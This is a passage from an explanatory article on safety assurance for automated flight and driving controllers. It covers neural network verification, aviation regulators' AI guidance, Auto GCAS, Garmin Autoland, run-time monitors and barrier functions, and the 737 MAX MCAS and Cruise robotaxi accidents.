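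They applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise climbs and descents rather than the turns of ACAS Xu. In some scenarios, they proved the networks safe for unlimited time. In others, they found collisions and mapped every region of situations that leads to one. Engineers could use this map to retrain the networks or design a fallback controller.

This approach requires an envelope that has already been proved safe. Collision avoidance is a good candidate because researchers had already spent years working out its safe regions. The guarantee holds only under the assumptions used to prove the envelope, so if one of them is that the intruder flies straight, the network has not been proved safe against an intruder that turns.

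### How large a network can be, and how reliable the answer is

Researchers compare network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must prove the property or produce a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of very different sizes.

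| Network's task | Weights and constants | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 6 |
| Certifying the safety of simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The two smallest entries concern closed-loop behaviour. For the control tasks, the designers combined the physics, the controller and the safety conditions in a single network. The verifier must show that, from every state certified as safe, the system respects its constraints and stays within the certified states. For the quadrotor, they replaced the equations of flight with a small network that approximates them, so the proof applies to that network, not to the equations themselves. These closed-loop proofs are now routine enough to use as test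 problems, but the networks are tiny.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, leaving about 6% unsolved. A basic tool written as a baseline solved 1,551. These shares depend heavily on which tasks people submit and how long the verifiers may run. The ACAS Xu checks, for example, have a limit of 116 seconds each. When one team tried to verify 60,000 properties of image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, about 5% of the checks ran out of time, including 14% of those for one classifier.

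Wrong answers are a more serious problem than missing ones, because an engineer might rely on a false proof. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another because of tiny rounding differences, so they scored the results twice. When they required an exact violation, they counted 62 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from three of the seven tools. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth raised the count to 495, from five tools. SobolBox accounted for most of them under either rule. It relies on sampling, and its developer states that its claims of safety are not proofs.

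Under the organisers' stricter rules for 2026, an input must satisfy the specification exactly, and a counterexample that breaks the property only within a small tolerance no longer refutes another tool's proof. Eight of the 13 tools still had at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. The winner had one, and a tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

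Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, had no recorded errors on a few thousand tasks. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The result is encouraging, but a verifier is a large program that can contain bugs whoever writes it. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool that reports success to supply a proof that a separate program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

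### Why camera images are harder

The properties of ACAS Xu are easy to write because each input has a physical meaning. "The intruder is straight ahead and less than 5,000 feet away" is a range of bearings and a range of distances. A network that takes camera images receives only the brightness of pixels. Nobody can write down a range of pixel values that contains every picture of a pedestrian and no picture without one, so the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake" cannot be stated exactly in terms of the network's inputs.

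The number of possible images makes this worse. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible versions. They also observed in 2018 that researchers had no agreed formal definition of what it means for such a network to be correct. This is the main difficulty, and a faster computer would not solve it.

The usual substitute is local robustness. The verifier takes one picture with a known label and checks that small changes do not alter the network's answer. In one competition benchmark, a robot's camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof rules out some strange failures, but smoke, glare or a person lying in the road changes a picture far more than the proof covers.

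Păsăreanu and colleagues propose verifying the neural network separately from the rest of the system. Suppose a car must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. Engineers can prove that the braking system stops the car in time whenever it receives the label "red". They also need a guarantee that the network labels red lights correctly, which Păsăreanu and colleagues would build from regions around known pictures, as they did for ACAS Xu. Together, the two guarantees cover every picture inside a proven region. For other pictures, the car would need a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and takes a fail-safe action.

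Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. In the taxiing example from the competition, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The controller steers by the picture the generator produces. The combined network has only four inputs, so a verifier can handle it, and properties can again be stated in terms of the aircraft's position. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce from those inputs. If the generator never produces a picture of a vehicle stopped on the taxiway, the proof does not cover that emergency.

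### What aviation authorities ask for

For conventional aircraft software, authorities expect manufacturers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This tracing does not work for a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement. Authorities and standards bodies have therefore been preparing separate guidance for learned components.

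Formal verification may provide part of the evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on it in 2023. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that Collins supplied for networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life. Its properties require the estimate to change little when sensor readings change slightly, to move in the right direction as the readings shift, and to stay within an expected range. Engineers can write these properties because they know how wear should affect the estimate.

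In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal does not bind manufacturers. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them; EASA left more autonomous systems for later. A network that advises a remote pilot would fit that scope more easily than one that takes over when no pilot can respond.

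SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have jointly drafted a development process for products that contain machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). The process, still a draft at the end of 2025, concentrates on models that finish their training before they enter service.

The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan and does not set approval requirements. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and learning from experience. It also distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. The ACAS Xu networks are learned systems, so a proof or a collision found in one copy applies to every identical copy until someone retrains the networks.

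## Automatic take-over in aircraft emergencies

ACAS X and its neural-network versions only give advice, so their safety depends partly on how a pilot responds. Two systems already in service take control of the aircraft, but only in an emergency. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. Garmin Autoland chooses an airport and lands a small civil aircraft there without help from anyone on board.

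### Why warnings were not enough

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers.

The Air Force first tried to prevent crashes with warnings. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why the warnings failed. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when nothing is wrong, and pilots learn to ignore it. Other pilots miss the warning because they are overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training did not prevent the crashes either.

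An automatic system does not have to allow for a pilot's reaction time, so it can wait to take over until the pilot could no longer avoid the ground. By then there is little doubt that something is wrong.

In 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's own magazine, reports that the instructor repeatedly radioed "Two recover" as the student's aircraft dived. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb. Fighter Sweep, a military flying blog, gives figures for what appears to be the same dive. The aircraft was descending at a 55-degree angle about two seconds before the take-over, which happened at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (about 1,100 feet per second).

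At that speed and angle, an aircraft descends about 900 feet every second. Pulling level at 5 g takes roughly another 3,800 feet if its speed stays constant. Shapiro reports that the aircraft got below 4,400 feet, about 4,400 feet lower than where Auto GCAS took over. The pull accounts for most of that drop, which leaves a little over half a second for the aircraft to roll upright and start to pull.

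### Predicting the escape path

Auto GCAS continually recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull. The prediction starts from the aircraft's current state and includes a short delay before the manoeuvre and a climb after it.

The system also needs the terrain heights along that path. The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below but could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992, engineers replaced it with a digital map of terrain heights. The system finds the aircraft's position on the map and scans a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft. If the aircraft is turning, the fan bends into the turn. In a steep dive, the system scans an octagonal area because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.

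The system then divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each strip. This produces a side-view profile of the terrain, which is quick to compare with the predicted path. The comparison is conservative because a hill near the edge of the scanned area counts as though it were straight ahead. If any part of the predicted path touches the profile, the system commands a recovery, which the engineers call a fly-up.

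A light aircraft cannot pull 5 g and may be unable to climb over a mountain, but it can often turn away from one. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details* describes openGCAS, software that predicts three escape paths: a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. It adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet to the terrain to allow for calculation time and for errors in the aircraft's position, the predicted path and the map. A path fails when it dips into the buffer. The software waits until all three paths have failed and then flies the one that failed last. Since that path has just entered the buffer, the escape works only if the errors are no larger than the designers allowed for.

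### Why preventing collisions comes third

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system becomes inactive.

This is a strict ranking, like the drone's, but the order looks odd because saving the pilot comes last. A system that never acted would satisfy the first two requirements. The ranking makes more sense if those two requirements limit when the system may act, and saving the pilot is its goal within those limits.

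*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a briefing by Skoog, the NASA manager of the flight tests, explains "do no harm" as manoeuvring only when it is reasonably certain that this will not make matters worse. For example, openGCAS does not act if the sensor for the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and roll) is faulty, even if the aircraft is about to hit a mountain. If the software acted on a false reading, it might treat an inverted aircraft as upright and pull it into the ground.

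The requirement not to interfere exists because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, where an unexpected climb could itself cause a collision. Pilots may also disable a system that keeps interrupting them, as they do with TCAS near parallel runways. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), an FAA-sponsored study, reports the same problem with ground warnings in private aircraft.

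Following the ranking literally, however, would mean letting a pilot die rather than disrupting a training exercise. Waiting until the last moment to intervene removes most of this conflict between the second and third requirements, because hardly any mission requires a pilot to fly where only an immediate 5 g pull would avoid hitting the ground. Landing is an exception because it always involves flying towards the ground, so openGCAS does not intervene during landings. The remaining conflict means that the system will not prevent some crashes.

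Griffin and colleagues required the part that commands the fly-up to meet flight-safety standards and run on redundant computers, because it can override the pilot's inputs. The map and the predictions could run on ordinary computers. Separate integrity monitors check whether those parts are working well enough for a fly-up to be safe.

### Testing and the record in service

Testers had to dive a real aircraft at the ground and still be able to save it if the system failed. Skoog describes how they measured the danger by the available reaction time, the time between the automatic recovery and the last moment when a recovery would still work. The team simulated every run first. Over smooth terrain, they began with at least four seconds and reduced this to three, then two, and finally no less than 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. The tests included dives of up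 to 90 degrees and runs that began with the aircraft upside down.

The programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 fly-ups, with no failures by Shapiro's account. The pilots knew what was coming and could abort, so the tests are good evidence about the prediction and the manoeuvre but weaker evidence about faults that nobody had planned for. *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, 2010) reports that an engineer on board the final flight saw dust rising from the desert floor but no unwanted fly-ups.

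The system entered service in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's count is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts may differ because the two organisations last updated their pages at different times. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, but gives no new count.

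This is a strong record for a system that acts so rarely. In 2016, the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet, and both counts are already higher. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but harder when a disoriented pilot might have recovered a moment later.

There is much less evidence on unwanted activations, because the two organisations publish counts of saves but not of unneeded fly-ups. Edwards Air Force Base describes changes made after 2010 to the predictions, recoveries and height buffers, partly to make such fly-ups less likely. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that the system was generally well received. Pilots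 would probably be less positive if it often took control without reason, but interviews cannot establish how often this happens.

Auto GCAS also depends on the aircraft's other systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 crashed in South Korea after a partial electrical failure that began 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems started to fail, including the navigation system and Auto GCAS. The pilot thus lost the automatic backup at the same time as instruments that help a pilot avoid hitting the ground.

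Civil versions are at an earlier stage. LeClair and colleagues draw on 53 flights in a light aircraft, in which an experimental system avoided the ground in recreations of real accidents. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the system's software. Autopilots in such aircraft usually pull less than 2 g, but early results suggest this may be enough if the system can choose among several escape paths.

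### From pilots to learned controllers

Auto GCAS is a run-time monitor for an aircraft whose main controller is a human pilot. Nobody can verify a pilot, but engineers can check what happens when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The same approach can work for a neural network that is too large or complicated to verify.

In the general design, known as Simplex, an advanced controller does the everyday work and may be unverified. A simple fallback controller has a verified way to keep the system safe. A switch hands control to the fallback while it can still work. ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with complex functions, describes methods of this kind under the name "run-time assurance". The NASA software that LeClair and colleagues tested used such a design.

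The proof relies on recoverable states, which are those from which the fallback can keep the system safe. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the switch always activates the fallback before the system leaves the recoverable states, the system stays safe whatever the advanced controller does. This is a closed-loop property, but proving it requires a model only of the switch, the fallback and the physical world, so the size of the neural network makes no difference.

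Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. If v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking rate, the car needs

d = vt + v²/2b = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore act by the time the obstacle is 43.3 metres away. If it acts much earlier, it will interrupt ordinary driving, and if it acts later, the car will hit the obstacle. The answer is only as good as the assumed braking and delay.

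| Real conditions | Distance needed to stop | Result if the monitor acts at 43.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 43.3 m | Stops just in time |
| Delay of 1 second | 53.3 m | Hits the obstacle at 11.0 m/s |
| Slippery road, braking at 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | Hits the obstacle at 14.1 m/s |

A monitor that checks the distance ten times a second must also allow for the 2 metres that the car travels between checks.

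### Shields and barrier functions

A shield applies this reasoning to individual decisions. Engineers use a model to list in advance the actions that leave the system recoverable in each situation. The shield allows the learned controller's proposed action if it is on the list and otherwise replaces it with one that is. The list is a control envelope like the one in the car-following example, but the shield enforces it while the system runs, so engineers don't have to prove that the network stays within it.

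A barrier function measures how much safety margin is left. Call the margin h, so that the system is safe while h is zero or more. The controller may take only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may then shrink by only a limited fraction of itself each second, so it can approach zero but never become negative.

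For the car, ignoring the delay, a suitable margin is h = d − v²/12, the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. With α set at 0.5 per second and the car travelling at 20 metres per second, the rule works like this:

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 73.3 m | 40 m | No acceleration |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | Braking at 3 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Full braking at 6 m/s² |

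A barrier function of this kind intervenes early and gently, while Auto GCAS intervenes late and forcefully. Early intervention suits a passenger car, where sudden braking is unpleasant and may surprise the driver behind. A fighter pilot whose job requires flying close to the ground would find early intervention intolerable. A designer can make the barrier function intervene later by choosing a larger α, which lets the margin shrink faster.

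*A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) combined a learned driving network with a rule-based emergency brake for a left turn across oncoming traffic. The network had to learn when to go ahead of an approaching car and when to let it pass. The brake took over according to rules based on the positions and speeds of both cars. It also operated during training, and each activation reduced the network's reward, so the network learned to avoid triggering it.

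In simulation, the combined system met its goals for safety, speed and comfort. But the scenario had only one other car, and the rules needed accurate information about it. Braking is a good fallback only before the turning car enters the other car's path. After that, stopping could leave it in the way, and accelerating might be safer.

### When there is no safe fallback

The proof for a run-time monitor assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of the car in the braking example, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and hits the pedestrian at about 14.8 metres per second, even though the monitor reacts at once. The car could have stopped in time only if it had been travelling at no more than about 14.5 metres per second. The monitor could enforce that limit, but only if its designers had assumed that someone might step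 out there. If they assumed a pedestrian behind every parked van, the car would have to drive very slowly on most city streets.

A fault can also leave an aircraft unable to carry out the fallback. In December 2025, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team lost thrust at low altitude after blades broke in its engine. *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the pilot could not restore enough thrust and ejected about four minutes later. The article does not mention Auto GCAS, but a fly-up could not have saved the aircraft, because without enough thrust it could have climbed only briefly by trading speed for height.

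Sometimes the fallback exists but harms someone. If a motorcyclist is following the car too closely, hard braking may protect the pedestrian but injure the motorcyclist. A monitor that checks only the road ahead will always brake. In effect, its designers have ranked the pedestrian above the motorcyclist, perhaps without noticing. Even stopping and staying put can cause harm, as the Cruise robotaxi accident in the next section shows.

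The drone with failed brakes has no harmless route, so a monitor, like the ethical governor, would have nothing to switch to unless its designers had first ranked the harms. Run-time monitors are therefore most useful in emergencies with a known safe response. Auto GCAS has a strong record partly because climbing to avoid the ground is nearly always harmless to everyone.

### How Garmin Autoland takes over

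Autoland has a harder task than Auto GCAS because it must complete the flight. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can engage by itself if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that after a loss of pressure, the aircraft first makes an emergency descent to 15,000 feet, and Autoland then engages if the pilots do not intervene.

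The automatic start is important because a lack of oxygen can confuse pilots before they realise anything is wrong. If the system waited for them to press a button, they might never do so.

Autoland then selects an airport using factors such as weather and runway length (Ryan, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*). A pilot who has had a heart attack needs to reach a hospital quickly, but the nearest airport may have a short runway or bad weather, which would endanger everyone aboard. Garmin's engineers have to decide in advance how the system should weigh such risks against each other. Autoland flies to the chosen airport and broadcasts its intentions by radio. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

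The FAA first certified Garmin Autoland in 2020, for three types of small aircraft. More than 1,700 aircraft in service now have it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. LeClair and colleagues cite emergency autoland as a precedent for departing from classical certification methods, which they consider increasingly hard to apply to complex automatic systems. They also argue that regulators should weigh the chance that a safety system will cause harm against the deaths it could prevent.

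Suppose, using invented numbers, that on one flight in a million the pilot becomes incapacitated and nobody else aboard can fly. If Autoland succeeds in 95% of these emergencies, it prevents 0.95 crashes per million flights. A 5% failure rate would be unacceptable for equipment that lands every flight, but in these emergencies the people aboard would almost certainly die without Autoland.

Unwanted take-overs change the calculation because they can happen on any flight. Suppose one occurs in every 10,000 flights. If one in 1,000 of them causes a crash, the system adds 0.1 crashes per million flights, far fewer than it prevents. If one in 100 causes a crash, it adds one crash per million flights and does slightly more harm than good. This is why "do no harm" matters even for a system meant to save lives, and why the pilot must be able to switch Autoland off.

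### The landing on 20 December 2025

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was on a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft landed safely 36 minutes after take-off.

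Early accounts differed on what had started the system. Ryan's original report said the pilot had become incapacitated, but AVweb, which published it, later added an update calling the activation a conscious decision by the crew. Daleo, in *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, reports the operator's chief executive as saying Autoland activated on its own after the cabin pressure fell too low. The update and the chief executive's account could both be partly right, since according to the operator's full statement, the system engaged automatically and the pilots then chose to leave it on.

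They had several reasons, according to the statement. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not keep some of the emergency system's functions and turn off the rest. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

Most of these details come from the operator, which was responsible for the flight. The FAA said in December 2025 that it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Neither agency initially said who or what had activated the system. Flight data could help establish whether anyone pressed the button and when the pilots first had a chance to cancel.

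The landing shows that the whole chain can work outside a test. The aircraft descended, navigated, communicated, landed and stopped in winter weather, using equipment that a workshop had fitted to an airframe built in 1984. This is valuable closed-loop evidence, because a mistake at any stage could have ended in a crash. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time could easily succeed on its first attempt.

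It was also a fairly easy test in some respects. Autoland chose the planned destination, so the landing is weak evidence of how well the system chooses between unfamiliar airports. Two conscious pilots were ready to correct a mistake, which would not be true on the flights where Autoland matters most.

The radio messages were less satisfactory. A synthetic voice repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were awake. Another pilot in the area told AIN that he also heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure, but only a couple of times. The tower treated the aircraft as having no radio contact, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic.

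The false report of incapacitation came from a rule that treats an active Autoland as a sign that the pilots cannot fly. Pilots who choose to leave the system on give it the same input as pilots who are unconscious, so the broadcast was wrong even though the rule worked as written. Assuming incapacitation was reasonable and did no apparent harm here, but in another emergency a false report could lead controllers to stop trying to reach a crew who had useful information.

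## Rules applied to false information: the Boeing 737 MAX and a Cruise robotaxi

Autoland's false report of incapacitation did no apparent harm. Two other systems following human-written rules also acted on false information, with far worse results. On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, a function called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because of false sensor readings, and 346 people died. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, recorded the impact at the wrong place on the car, and pulled over with her underneath.

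### What MCAS did

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that the engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

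The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped investigate both crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it. MCAS activated when the pilots were flying manually, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and moved it back once the measured angle fell below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If they did and the measured angle stayed above the threshold, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

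This behaviour is reasonable when the measurement is right, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack, the reading falls and MCAS stops. But if a sensor reads much too high, the reading may stay above the threshold even as the nose drops, so MCAS keeps repeating its command.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. In its summary of the 737 MAX review, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

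Small errors by the pilots add up over repeated activations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilots reverse 90% of each nose-down movement. After ten activations, the stabiliser is as far out of position as if they had ignored one activation. At the rate in the first crash, about one activation every 18 seconds, this would take three minutes.

### Three flights with a false reading

The NTSB's account of the flights comes from the preliminary accident reports. On the first flight, the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was adjusting its own stabiliser. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric control. When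 he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

On 29 October 2018, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610, and the sensors still disagreed. MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds, the crew reversed the movement, and MCAS acted again five seconds later. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which should have kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

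The crew had little chance of connecting the flaps with the problem. Information about MCAS had disappeared from the draft flight crew operating manual during certification, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). That report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

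On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left sensor read 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the right one. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed this and fully reversed the next movement, and the crew then apparently used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on their control columns to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests someone had turned the electric control back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft pitched down and crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

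The cutout switches were the fallback for this failure. They prevented further movements but did not undo earlier ones, so the aircraft was harder to fly if the crew used them late. In effect, Boeing relied on the pilots to act as the run-time monitor.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

During certification, manufacturers rate possible failures by severity, and the rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It expected such a failure to be rare and to cause problems such as reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew.

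Boeing tested this rating with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could feel heavier controls and see the nose drop and the trim wheel turn. But the engineers did not simulate the false reading that might trigger MCAS, so the pilots did not get the stall warning and disagreement alerts that would come with it.

Four assumptions supported the assessment.

| Boeing assumed that | What happened |
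|---|---|
| Pilots would easily recognise an unwanted command and could counter it with the normal controls. | The crews faced several alerts at once. They countered many of the movements, but MCAS kept acting. |
| Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength. | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling to stay level. The NTSB does not judge whether this took exceptional strength. |
| Pilots would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the controls. | The Ethiopian captain began adjusting it about 12 seconds after the first movement started, and only partly reversed that movement. |
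| Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. | Neither accident crew carried out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser during the first movement. |

The assumed response time was thus "immediate". According to FAA guidance, the extra forces on the controls after a failure would not last for "any significant duration", because the pilot would act at once. JATR concluded that the guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures needed updating. It also found that the accident crews' actions did not match the third assumption.

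Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts of about ten seconds, and pilots could reverse each movement with their switches. Intermittent movements that pilots can reverse may look less like a runaway.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would, but that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. The evidence therefore shows that the assumptions were unreliable, but does not settle how well each pilot performed.

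MCAS appears to have done what its designers specified, activating on a high reading and again when the reading stayed high. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were also consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for certifying a changed version of an existing aircraft. That process handled individual changes well but did not adequately cover their combined effects or human factors. JATR did not conclude that the aircraft met every requirement. The documents were so fragmented that the panel had difficulty judging compliance, and it asked the FAA to review compliance with three regulations.

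The design had also changed during certification. JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, described MCAS as evolving from a "relatively benign" system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to lower speeds. After a revision in 2016, Boeing repeated the hazard assessment in a simulator and kept the rating. But JATR found that the safety documents did not consistently reflect the changes and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions.

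The NTSB's seven recommendations include asking manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, developing better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and designing systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. These concern validation, since the specification left out how people respond to a confusing emergency, and none requires proving anything more about the MCAS code.

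### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal.

Cruise (2024) later gave California regulators a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table below combines Exponent's findings with a timeline from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) by Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who compiled it from the same documents. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

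| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi detects the pedestrian and begins tracking her. |
| −7.9 | She steps into the road. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −7.7 | The robotaxi predicts that she will cross its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. It is now moving at about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision. |
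| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is moving at 17.6 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. |
| −0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer. Its speed is 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
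| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a fault response, and the robotaxi begins to stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver left the scene.

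Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Findings against Cruise are therefore more convincing, such as Exponent's statement that an attentive human driver would not have continued after the impact without investigating.

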